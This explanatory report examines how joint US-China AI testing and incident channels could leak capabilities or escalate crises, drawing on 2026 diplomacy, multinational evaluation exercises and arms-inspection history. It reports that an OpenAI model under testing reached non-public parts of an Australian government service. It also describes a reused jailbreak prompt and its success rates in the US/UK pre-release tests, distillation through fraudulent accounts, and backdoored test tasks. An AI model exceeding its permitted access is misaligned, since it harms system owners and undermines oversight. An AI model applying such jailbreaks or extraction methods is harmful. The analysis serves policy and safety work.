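# Escalation and capability-leakage risks of joint international AI testing and crisis channels

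## What joint AI tests and crisis channels are, and why they worry people

In joint AI testing, two or more governments, or institutes that work for them, evaluate the same AI model or run the same evaluation together. A crisis channel is an agreed line between governments for urgent messages, such as the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. Governments have become interested in both because AI models have started to cause trouble across borders. In June 2026, a model that the American company OpenAI was training and testing got into non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). If the service had been Chinese, officials in Beijing might have mistaken the intrusion for an American attack. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed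 to set up a channel for AI incidents.

### The basic terms

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. Evaluators might ask a model a few hundred questions about dangerous viruses, or place it in a simulated company network and see how far it gets. The result depends a lot on how hard they try to get the model's best performance, which is called elicitation. A model that fails with a bare instruction may succeed with better prompts, with tools such as a web browser, or after some extra training. A test with little elicitation can therefore badly understate what the model could do for a determined user.

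Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a model. Anyone who has them can run the model and alter it, for instance by training it to stop refusing dangerous requests. Many companies let customers use a model over the internet without sharing the weights. This distinction matters when an outsider asks to test a model, because letting them question it doesn't require giving them the weights.

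AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. Other countries followed, and some institutes have since changed their names. Their staff know how to run evaluations, which makes the institutes the natural partners for a joint test.

The remaining terms come from arms control. A notification is a message telling another government about an event it might otherwise misread, such as a missile test, which looks much like a missile attack for the first few minutes. A confidence-building measure is an agreed practice, short of arms limits, that aims to reduce misunderstanding between rivals. Examples include setting up a hotline and announcing large military exercises in advance. Because neither side has to give up weapons, rivals who trust each other very little can sometimes still agree on these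 measures.

### How much each kind of cooperation reveals

Two governments can cooperate on testing while revealing more or less to each other. They reveal least by exchanging only methods, such as how to write a good test, how many attempts to give the model, how to grade its answers, and how to find out whether it had already seen those answers in training. Neither government has to name a model. But a government that shares its test of whether a model can help make biological weapons shows which dangers it takes seriously, and good methods for drawing out a model's abilities are useful to anyone who wants to get more out of it, for whatever purpose.

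Exchanging results goes further. Suppose American officials told their Chinese counterparts that a model had broken into a simulated network in seven attempts out of ten. The Chinese side would learn what is now possible and roughly how far ahead or behind its own companies are, but not how to build the model. It would also have to take the figure on trust, because it could not check the result from the number alone.

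Testing one model together eases that problem, since both teams watch the same model give the same answers. It also reveals the most, though how much depends on the evaluators' access. They may type questions through an interface that the developer supervises, or they may receive the model's weights. Institutes from several friendly countries have already run joint exercises. The plans that American officials have described for China are far more modest and amount to exchanging methods.

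### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The American side raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese side complained about American restrictions, and the meeting produced no joint statement. In Lima that November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The commitment was narrow and included no means of verification.

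The subject came up again in 2026, during an unusually frequent series of summits between Xi and President Donald Trump. They met in Beijing in May and announced new channels for consultation. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, with contributions from specialists, describes the promise of those channels as uncertain.

The two governments then took up AI in their trade talks. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng met in New York on 20 September, and China Daily's account, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), mentions AI only in its last sentence. Four days later China's commerce ministry described this as the two countries' first dialogue on AI under their economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). They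 had already discussed AI in Geneva, outside that mechanism. Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) reports that Bessent disclosed a US proposal for each government to notify the other of AI incidents that bear on national security.

Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. On the second morning, Trump posted that he wanted to leave "super intelligence", his administration's name for all AI, "exactly where it is". He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). Hours later, Xi stood next to Trump and spoke of keeping AI under human control. Roytburg took the New York proposal as an early sign that the administration's public position and private diplomacy were not fully consistent.

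Late on 25 September the White House published a fact sheet announcing a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for SI incidents, and the Chinese government confirmed both the next day. The two governments also agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, which China's foreign ministry included in its one-page statement on the summit, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, promptly wrote that international dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", in a post that Stan quotes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). The Chinese government was warmer, calling the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China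 says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

On 7 October, Senator Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the US Senate Commerce Committee, proposed a more specific hotline between the US and China, modelled on the one between Washington and Moscow (Prokerala, *US senator proposes AI crisis hotline with China*, 2026). The two governments would use it when a major AI malfunction, a loss of control over an autonomous system or another serious incident threatened either country's security.

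The hotline to Beijing is part of a six-point framework that is mostly domestic. The federal National Institute of Standards and Technology would write safety requirements for models capable of catastrophic harm. Independent auditors would examine those models before release, and government and outside experts would keep testing them. Cantwell also wants the US government to share information about serious incidents with allies and coordinate export controls to keep the most advanced American AI from adversaries. The framework is not binding unless Congress or the executive branch acts on it.

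Bessent gave the fullest American description on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also records the accompanying warning that the two countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) summarizes Bessent as saying that either nation could use the incident channel to alert the other promptly to serious incidents involving its own models.

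Six days later the US Commerce Department announced tighter limits on Chinese access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Trump and Xi then met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside a summit of Pacific economies. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting that left the chip dispute unresolved.

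### Two accounts of one agreement

The September texts from the White House and the Chinese government match closely. In both, as quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the two countries set up a dialogue on risks and benefits and agree to establish a channel for incidents. The texts differ on terminology and timing. The White House reported that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", while the Chinese government wrote "AI" throughout, as did Xinhua, the state news agency, in *Urgent* (2026). The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", which would allow an earlier meeting, while the Chinese government promised it "in November 2026".

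The two accounts differ more on testing. EconoTimes points out that China's public summary did not list checks on models before release, or human authority over important decisions, as areas of work. Chinese officials may have accepted both in private, but the only public evidence of the plan to exchange testing methods is one American official's statement that he expected it to happen.

The gap widened after Shenzhen, when Trump told NBC that the leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", then said that they "didn't get into the definition", as reported in BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). On the same day, Trump spoke against strong regulation, which Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasted with Xi's call for safety cooperation.

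In an interview on 20 November, Treasury Secretary Bessent listed among the trip's major achievements an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. If both governments keep to it, the agreement goes well beyond the 2024 nuclear statement. But Bessent described it in two ways, both reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). One version covers "any military decisions", while the other covers only the launch of a "major military operation" and would leave many smaller decisions to machines.

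The Chinese readout supports neither version directly. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls on the two countries to strengthen communication and coordination against AI safety risks and to ensure that AI always remains under human control. His call is general and does not mention armed forces. The readout does not mention guardrails or the incident channel.

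The "minimum guardrails" come from a television interview. The Chinese text has no equivalent, and no known White House document contains the phrase. One leader described the undertaking and said the two had not defined it, so officials have very little to carry out.

It is also unclear whether the promised November exchange took place. Two days before the summit, the governments had not announced a date for the exchange. The Chinese readout mentions no session of the dialogue, and Bessent did not report one the day after the summit. The leaders evidently talked about AI in Shenzhen, and their governments could count that as the exchange, but neither the readout nor Bessent called it that. As of early December 2026, there is no public confirmation that the dialogue has met since the leaders founded it.

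### What nobody has defined

The largest gap is that the White House fact sheet does not define "incident", as Stan noted. Berkowitz added in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it was not clear what kinds of notification each side would give the other. American officials have described the incidents in at least two ways. In New York they proposed that the two countries notify each other of incidents related to national security. In the November speech Bessent spoke of serious incidents involving a country's own models.

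These definitions would cover different events. Suppose the model in the Australian case had entered a Chinese statistics office instead. The incident would meet half of Bessent's description because the model was an American company's. But OpenAI reported no evidence that anyone's individual records had been reached, and officials could argue for days over whether the incident was serious or touched national security. Or suppose a criminal gang downloaded a Chinese model and used it to attack an American hospital. Bessent has complained of "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers use in this way. The incident would clearly involve a Chinese model, but it's possible that nobody in Beijing would know about it, and the US government would be best placed to raise the alarm. Cantwell's definition handles the malfunctions better because it starts from the threat to either country, but someone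 would still have to judge how grave a threat must be to count.

Neither government has said who would staff the channel. The talks so far have gone through a Treasury Secretary and a Vice-Premier who handle trade, and the armed forces are to have their own crisis arrangement. An AI system probing a military network would not clearly be the responsibility of either group.

What should happen after an alert is also undecided. The receiving government might owe a reply, have the right to ask technical questions, or be expected to hold back from retaliation while both sides investigate. According to EconoTimes's summary of his article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Christopher LaRoche argues that the two countries have no shared criteria for when to give notice and no common understanding of how to respond. He thinks one side could therefore misread a technical event as an attack.

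### The expected benefits and the three worries

Supporters say shared testing methods could help both countries find dangerous abilities in a model before its release, and a working channel could stop an accident from turning into a confrontation. 千龙网's *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026), a Chinese commentary, expresses hope for shared experience and joint assessment that would reduce misjudgments. Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, told the UN Security Council in September that governments should start with small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to verify each other's commitments, and then a global alert system. Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, also an American company, called for fast, shared incident reporting. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press, in a report carried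 by ABC News, that working-level contacts and crisis mechanisms could make stability between the two powers more durable than their leaders' personal diplomacy could.

One worry is capability leakage, in which a rival gains abilities or sensitive knowledge as a side effect of cooperation. Evaluators learn what a model can do and how to get it to do it, and a visiting team might take that knowledge home, along with anything it learned about the model's design or the security around it. The worry is strongest in Washington, where officials regard American companies' lead as a security asset in itself. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, has suggested that cooperation might start with limited exchanges of technical information that reveal no sensitive details, and has warned that distrust between the governments could hold up progress.

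Another worry is that false messages sent over a crisis channel might provoke the escalation it was meant to prevent. A government could lie, for instance by reporting a deliberate attack as an accident, or by raising an alarm to see how the other side reacts. It could also send a false warning in good faith because its experts had misjudged what a model did or whose model it was. Officials who receive such a message have little time to check it, and they may respond with measures that the sender sees as hostile.

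The last worry is securitization, the international relations term for presenting an issue as a threat to survival, which justifies exceptional measures and secrecy. If governments treat AI mainly this way, they may classify the test results that cooperation depends on and see a rival's offers as manoeuvres. Countries outside the contest also have a stake in this. At the Security Council, Pakistan warned that measures taken in the name of safety must not become "instruments of denial of technology", which Roytburg read as a criticism of American chip controls. Bessent has insisted that the understanding on military AI has "nothing to do with competition", but in the same interview called the technological lead of American laboratories the best defence against Chinese models.

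## What a joint test can give away

A joint test has the same steps as any other evaluation. Someone writes the questions, works out how to get the model's best performance, connects to the model, runs the test and reports the scores. Any partner can leak sensitive information at each step, including a partner that doesn't own the model.

### From the questions to the report

Evaluators keep their best questions private because a model trained on them will score higher than its ability warrants. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, also recommends keeping questions or answers private. The network is made up of government institutes in nine countries and the European Union. A joint test could expose the questions. If a visiting team takes them home, developers there could train their next model on them, and a high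 score would then be no evidence of the model's ability.

The questions also show what a government fears, sometimes in detail. In 2024 the American and British AI safety institutes tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The British team used 32 hacking tasks it had developed privately, partly to capture specific ways someone might misuse a model (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

The network's first joint exercise, in late 2024, showed how much elicitation can add. American, British and Singaporean teams gave the same model the same reading-comprehension test. The model scored 73.3 out of 100 with the British team, 77.5 with the Singaporean team and 82.7 with the American team, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), as the network was then called. The Americans had told the model to reason step by step and had spent extra time refining their instructions. It matters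 little if a rival learns how to gain nine points on a reading test, but a method that did as much for hacking or virus design would be worth stealing. The network also advises evaluators to record every change they try, why they tried it and how it affected the results. Such records are good scientific practice, but they would also show a rival how to reproduce the gains.

The model's owner will care most about how much access testers get. Testers who can see the model's internal calculations, or train it further, can measure its abilities more accurately than those who can only type questions. They also have more chances to work out how it was built, tamper with it or steal the weights. Testers also like to ask developers about training data and safety measures, because this helps them find blind spots. The answers could also help a rival build a similar model and find gaps in the original's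 protections.

The software that runs the tests is less sensitive, and some of it is public, such as Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot. But the network advises evaluators to keep full logs of the tests, including everything the model received and produced, each action it took in the test environment, and the exact settings and instructions. A partner with these logs therefore has the questions, the elicitation method and the model's answers.

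It's hard to run a useful joint test without sharing those logs. In the 2024 exercise, the three teams also gave the model a set of school maths problems. Singapore's score was 89.9%, against 94.8% for Britain and 96.4% for the United States. The teams had to exchange code and logs and read them together to find out why. Their programs differed in how they picked out the model's final answer and how much text they let it write. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%. Partners who trusted each other less would have even more reason to ask for the logs, since they would want to rule out cheating as well as mistakes.

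The scores give away less, though a breakdown by task shows where a model is weak, and a score from before release shows a rival what is coming. Evaluators haven't settled how much to publish, which the network still counted among its open questions in February 2026, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. The Canadian institute has since proposed "selective disclosure" in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's innovation ministry (ISED). Evaluators would publish their aims, methods and uncertainties, but hold back details that could enable misuse or spoil the test. Examples of such details in UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) include test questions on hacking and on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear hazards, and insights into getting round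 a model's safeguards. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, stresses that the factors behind such decisions change, so institutes need to keep reviewing them.

### Four risks in four areas

The Canadian advice is about publication, whereas *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) looks at what rivals should share with each other. The paper starts from four risks. Safety work might advance the global frontier, meaning the most that any AI model can do, including harmful things. It might help a rival in particular to catch up or pull ahead. It might expose other sensitive information, for instance about a country's digital infrastructure if the partners are studying how well it would withstand an AI attack. Finally, it might let a hostile partner do harm, such as by hiding a backdoor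 (a secret way in) in software that both sides use.

They consider these risks in four areas of work. Verification means checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power was used to train it. Protocols are written procedures and best practices. Infrastructure is the equipment and software that safety researchers use, and evaluations are the tests themselves. The table summarizes their reasoning.

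| Area | Advancing the frontier | Advancing a rival | Exposing other secrets | Opening a way to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Unlikely if the check only confirms a known claim | Low if both sides already know the facts they are checking | Inspectors may see hardware and security systems | A backdoor could let a state fake compliance |
| Protocols | Unlikely, since they set down existing knowledge | Minimal where both sides share that knowledge | Little, unless the procedures go into security details | No direct access to AI systems, but states may bend standards to their own advantage |
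| Infrastructure | Possible, since research tools have many uses | Possible, but hard to hide from the other partners | Details of existing national systems | Misuse of shared computers, or backdoors |
| Evaluations | Mostly indirect, as developers chase higher scores | Elicitation methods, and a yardstick for building dangerous abilities | Depends on the subject: hacking is sensitive, bias much less so | Little from writing questions together, more from access to models and test systems |

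Bucknall and colleagues judge verification and protocols to be less challenging areas for cooperation than infrastructure and evaluations. Much of the difference is in how much new information the work produces. A verifier confirms something the other side has already declared, and both sides can agree in advance to check nothing else. People who write a protocol together can stick to what they both know. Evaluators, by contrast, try to learn things about a model that nobody knew, and some of their methods also improve the model. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" is valuable to evaluators, and developers now build the same instruction into some products. Even without such methods, a good test of a dangerous ability helps anyone trying to create that ability, because they can use it to check whether they are making progress.

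Infrastructure is risky to share because it has many uses. A computing cluster for safety research could also train a weapon-design model, and a partner who helps build shared software could tamper with it. Bucknall and colleagues make an exception for high-level testing software such as Inspect, which probably reveals nothing about national systems.

The ranking is the judgement of the paper's 22 authors, who reason from examples. They present no measurements and don't estimate how likely each leak is or how much a rival would gain. They also leave out the specific benefits of cooperating in each area, so a high-risk area could still be the most worthwhile. They say that their list of risks may be incomplete and that governments shouldn't avoid cooperating on evaluations and infrastructure because of the ranking. None of the 22 lists a Chinese institution, and researchers in Beijing might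 worry about different risks.

The four areas are also rather broad. A joint test for bias would probably leak less than a visit to a data centre, although the test is an evaluation and the visit is verification. What the partners test and how closely they look seem to matter at least as much as the area the work falls under. The American plan to exchange best practices with China nominally belongs under protocols, but it could come to include elicitation methods, which Bucknall and colleagues place under evaluations.

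### What the institutes' network has shared

The network launched in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and took its present name in December 2025. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States; China is not a member.

The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first exercise, which used Llama 3.1 405B, a model whose weights the American company Meta had already published. The tests were public as well. Besides the maths problems and the reading test, the Americans ran a set of questions in fourteen languages, and the model did best in English. The network acknowledged that the maths and reading tests were probably too easy to separate good models from very good ones, but it wanted to learn how to run a test together rather than find new results.

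In the second exercise, the members tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2, two more models with public weights, in ten languages. Human reviewers found errors in the automated grading, especially in languages with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) also describes a hacking strand in which members shared a little more. France contributed an internal set of 13,000 test prompts, which let other governments see how it tests for hacking. Britain ran each prompt ten times, and members studied the detailed records.

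The third exercise tested agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks. The network published the results in July 2025 (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account and does not list the United States among the participants. One strand covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The larger model behaved safely in about 46% of cases and the smaller one in about 23%. Automated graders disagreed with human reviewers in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the grader and the language.

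In the hacking strand, British, Australian and EU testers changed one setting at a time to measure its effect. The choice of test mattered most. Giving a model ten attempts at each task instead of five hardly reduced the uncertainty, and letting it write more than about a million tokens (short pieces of text) brought almost no further success. Making answers more random worsened one model's performance but didn't affect the other's. Bucknall and colleagues class elicitation findings of this kind as sensitive, and the network published them openly. But the findings are fairly general, and it's hard to see a rival gaining much from them.

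The testers withheld the models' names, using letters such as Model A and Model E, even though several had public weights. Singapore and South Korea have since run a follow-up test of how agents mishandle sensitive data in routine use (Singapore AISI and Korea AISI, 2026).

These tests show that friendly governments can test models together and learn from it. They provide very little evidence about leakage, because the members mostly used models and questions that were already public. Even within the network, members still have their own national interests. The American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions, according to CAISI (2026).

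### The American and British tests before release

The United States and Britain took a bigger risk with each other in late 2024, when their institutes tested two American companies' models before release. Each institute ran its own tests, and the two worked together on methods and on interpreting the results.

Both institutes published their hacking results from the first of these tests, on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ten attempts at each task, the model solved 90% of the British tasks rated suitable for a technically skilled non-expert and 36% of those meant for someone with one to three years' experience in cybersecurity. For biology, the American institute used a public set of questions and published the scores, while the British institute said only that it was not publishing its findings "at this time". It gave no reason, but biology is an obvious subject on which to be careful.

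The most sensitive thing to pass between the two governments was probably an attack prompt, a piece of text that gets a model to answer requests it should refuse. The British institute had privately developed it from a publicly known technique for the previous version of Claude, and it worked unchanged on the new version. On one public set of harmful requests, the new version complied 78% of the time on the first attempt and answered 98% of the requests within five attempts. The American institute then used the same prompt in its own tests. The published report describes it only as "Known Attack #1". Sharing the prompt was a sensible way for allies to save work, but if the partner had been a rival, Britain would have handed over a working tool for extracting dangerous help from a commercial model.

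For the second test, the institutes received a version of OpenAI's o1 that lacked some of the safeguards planned for its public release (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). The model also had trouble using tools and formatting its output, so the testers adjusted their instructions and added simple ways to recover from errors. With these changes, it solved 45% of the tasks in Cybench, a public set of 40 hacking challenges, while the best earlier model in the comparison solved 35%.

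Specialists from the National Security Agency (the American signals intelligence service) and the government's cybersecurity agency then read the records of o1's attempts and judged how realistic the tasks were. It made sense to ask them, since few people know more about hacking. But a foreign partner in such a test should expect intelligence officers to read whatever it contributes, and the Americans should expect the same from a Chinese team.

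### Copying a model through its answers

Someone who can only ask a model questions can still copy part of what it does through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission.

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of distilling its Claude models. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), they held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the laboratories allegedly went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic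 released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Anthropic says it identified the laboratories with high confidence from internet addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, reports from other companies. Its post doesn't include the underlying records, so outsiders can't check the attribution. Anthropic also has an interest in the matter, because it competes with the laboratories and supports the export controls that it says distillation undermines. But OpenAI has complained too. According to Just Security, it told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways round its access restrictions to harvest answers. None of the three laboratories had responded publicly to Anthropic's allegations when TechInformed published its report. Fortune (2026) pointed to the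 blurred line between the alleged conduct and standard industry practice.

A typical joint test would probably be a poor substitute, because it produces far fewer messages. In the American hacking test of o1, the model had ten attempts at each of 40 tasks and could write up to 100 messages per attempt, or at most 40,000 in total. MiniMax's alleged total is more than 300 times as large. But tests vary a lot, and the French prompts in the network's second exercise produced 130,000 answers, which is not far short of what Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek.

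The content of the answers matters as well as their number. Anthropic says the campaigns targeted reasoning, coding and tool use, and the log of a hacking test contains many examples of all three. The answers would also be better than average, because the testers would have worked hard to get the model's best performance. Evaluators often need to ask large numbers of similar questions about a narrow ability, which is the same pattern Anthropic's systems use to detect theft. According to Anthropic, security research programmes were already among the most common routes for setting up fraudulent accounts. A company that opened its model to a rival's testers would therefore want to limit the number of questions and have some say over who keeps the answers.

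### Two rivals test a model's hacking

Suppose American and Chinese evaluators agreed to test how well an unreleased American model can break into computer networks. Such a test would go well beyond anything the two governments have announced. Each team brings 20 private tasks. The model stays on American computers. The Chinese team sends it instructions through an interface, and the model attacks a simulated company network. Both teams keep the logs.

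The Chinese team learns most about the model. It sees which kinds of weakness the model can find, where it gives up and how much effort each success takes. It also gets a step-by-step record of every successful break-in, which Chinese developers could use as training material. The Americans learn less, because they could have tested the model alone, but they find out how it performs on tasks it has certainly never seen and with a different style of elicitation. They learn nothing directly about Chinese models. China would probably have to offer one of its own models for a second round before Washington considered the exchange fair.

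The advantage shifts to the Americans on test methods, because the model runs on their computers and they can record everything the Chinese team types, including tasks and tricks it would rather keep to itself. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, a position paper from 2025, argues more generally that current arrangements protect evaluators' privacy particularly badly. Unless the two sides used technical means to hide the instructions, the Chinese team might bring only second-rate tasks, which would make the test less useful to everyone. The Chinese team also sees the 20 American tasks, which reveal the kinds of attack that American experts consider worth testing.

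Each side also learns something about the other's defences. If the Chinese team finds a way past the model's refusals, that method may well work on the released version too, just as the British attack prompt carried over from one Claude model to the next. If the Americans monitor for suspicious use, the Chinese team learns what triggers the monitoring. A simulation of an invented company's network would reveal little about American networks, but a faithful copy of a real power company's network would show an attacker which software and alarms to expect. The Americans learn less about Chinese defences, although if a task used a flaw unfamiliar to them, they would learn that Chinese experts know about it.

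The tasks themselves can also be dangerous. A hacking task is a package of software that the host has to run, and a hostile partner could hide malicious code in it. Bucknall and colleagues warn that joint exercises can expose both the models and the test systems to this sort of tampering. Inspecting each package would help, but the malicious code could be hard to spot because hacking tasks contain suspicious code by design.

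The two sides could avoid most of these leaks by testing a released model on public tasks in a simulated computer network, which is more or less what the institutes' network does. They would still learn to run tests the same way and to trust each other's figures, but they would learn little about the dangers of the next model, which is what a government worried about AI attacks most wants to know.

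### What rivals can already find out

A joint test leaks only what a rival couldn't have learned otherwise, and rivals can learn a great deal on their own. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can test the model in private, with any elicitation method and as many attempts as they can pay for, so China would have gained no new access to Llama 3.1 by joining the network's first exercise. Even when a company keeps the weights, anyone who can get an account can run Cybench on the model from the day it goes on sale. If Anthropic's figures are right, Chinese laboratories got access even though the company refused to sell in China, and a few thousand supervised questions in a joint test would add little to that access.

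Much of the knowledge about testing is public too. The network's public guide explains elicitation, and the American and British reports describe how the testers built their agents and which tools they gave them. American and Chinese scientists also work together directly. They co-write more AI papers than researchers from any other two countries, according to Bucknall and colleagues, and in 2017 China overtook Britain as the main source of foreign co-authors for American research on AI safety.

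This is a strong argument for joint tests of released models, but a much weaker one for tests of unreleased models. Before release, a joint test could give a rival weeks or months of warning about what a model can do, and perhaps access to a version with fewer safeguards. Private test questions and unpublished attack prompts are also not legitimately available elsewhere. Some know-how is hard to convey in writing. The three teams in the 2024 exercise had public questions, public weights and weekly meetings, but they still had to go through each other's code before their maths scores agreed. A rival in those meetings would have learned some of the craft of testing, even though none of the material was secret.

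## When inspectors gather intelligence: Iraq and the Open Skies Treaty

Arms inspectors faced the problem of leakage long before AI testing began. An inspector who enters a factory to count missiles also sees how workers build them and who guards the gate, and both would be useful to someone planning to bomb the factory. This caused serious trouble for UN inspectors in Iraq in the 1990s. The Open Skies Treaty, under which rivals photographed each other's territory from the air, mostly kept leakage under control.

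### How much openness a deal can stand

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) uses game theory to work out when inspections can support an arms deal. In its model, state A fears that state B will build new weapons. A can respond with war, sanctions or weapons of its own, all of which do damage or use up resources. Or it can offer B better terms in their other disputes if B doesn't arm. Such a deal would leave both better off, but B may be tempted to accept the terms and arm in secret.

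With some of the symbols simplified, B will keep its word if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right-hand side is B's temptation to cheat. λ is the chance that one round of secret arming succeeds, G is how much better off B would be with the weapons than under punishment, and k is the cost of trying. The left-hand side is what B risks losing. S is the largest reward A can offer for compliance, and τ is the chance that A detects an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded. (A always learns of a successful attempt, because B wants A to know about its new strength.) δ is slightly below one, since both sides care a little less about the future than the present.

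Suppose, for illustration, that the things in dispute are worth 100 points. Without a deal, A ends up with 50 and B with 30, and the conflict wastes the other 20. One round of secret arming uses up 1 of B's points and has a one-in-ten chance of raising B's share from 30 to 90. The temptation is a tenth of that 60-point gain, minus 1, or 5 points. The reward at risk is 20 points. If we ignore δ, B will comply as long as A detects at least one in six of the unfinished attempts.

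If A's satellites and spies are that good, it needs no inspectors. Otherwise B has to admit A's inspectors, who may learn things that would help A in a war. B can shut the inspectors out and arm openly, which is worth 35 points to it in this example (a one-in-ten chance of 90 and a nine-in-ten chance of 30, minus the cost). B will therefore reject any deal that gives it less than 35 of the 100 points, which leaves at most 65 for A. If the inspectors' discoveries make an attack worth more than 65 to A, no division of the points will keep both sides in the deal.

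Openness therefore has a minimum, below which B would cheat, and a maximum, above which A would attack or build up its own forces. The minimum tends to rise as A learns more, because A then needs a larger share to stay in the deal and has less left to reward B. If the minimum exceeds the maximum, no level of openness is acceptable, and the two states arm or fight even though both would have preferred a deal. If inspections revealed only whether B was arming, some deal would always be possible, however strong B's temptation to cheat, because B could open up until A was sure to catch any cheating.

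How bad the trade-off gets depends on how much inspectors need to see and what other secrets are in the same place. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspectors, since battleships take years to build and spies could count them. Limits on armies and aircraft would have required inspections. Britain refused, partly because France might see how few weapons Britain had, which one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". Like AI models, cyber weapons aren't large objects that look different from civilian ones, which is why Coe and Vaynman expect them to be much harder to limit than warships.

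The three settings they study (Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War) account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries. That figure measures the size of the arms races, not how much of it the trade-off caused. The model also assumes a deal that limits weapons, whereas the American and Chinese agreement of September 2026 sets no limits. A joint AI test under that agreement would therefore have no cheating to detect and could reveal far less than an arms inspection must.

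### Borrowed experts

The UN Security Council created UNSCOM, its Special Commission on Iraq, under the 1991 Gulf War ceasefire. Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles, while the International Atomic Energy Agency took the lead on its nuclear programme. In return, the Council would let Iraq export oil again. Rolf Ekéus, the Swedish diplomat who ran UNSCOM until 1997, expected a quick technical job. In an interview for the Yale-UN Oral History (2000), he recalled rushing to start because each day of delay cost Iraq about $30 million. Within a month or two it was clear that Iraq was lying about what it had.

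UNSCOM had to borrow most of its experts from governments, because few other people knew how to make the weapons it was looking for. Ekéus told Krasno (1998) that six or seven countries supplied almost all the biologists. He also asked China for missile experts, but China declined in order to protect its own programmes. Ekéus sympathised, saying that experts who work together every day may keep their national secrets for a month or two but then start comparing notes about how they do things at home. So China worried about capability leakage even though its experts would have been the inspectors.

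Ekéus made every expert sign a contract to report only to him. Governments that wanted information had to ask him for it, and he removed sensitive details such as the names of companies that had supplied Iraq. He believed most of the experts kept to the contract.

Keeping intelligence services at a distance was harder. UNSCOM used an American U-2 spy plane. The American pilot was formally under UNSCOM's command, but professional analysts of U-2 photographs work for intelligence services. Scott Ritter, a former US Marine intelligence officer, joined UNSCOM in 1991 to help set up an analysis unit. When American analysts wouldn't give him enough of their time, he took the film to Israel, with Washington's permission. Keiger (2006) regards UNSCOM's lack of its own intelligence capability as a crucial weakness, and finds the same weakness in the Allied inspectorate in Germany in the 1920s.

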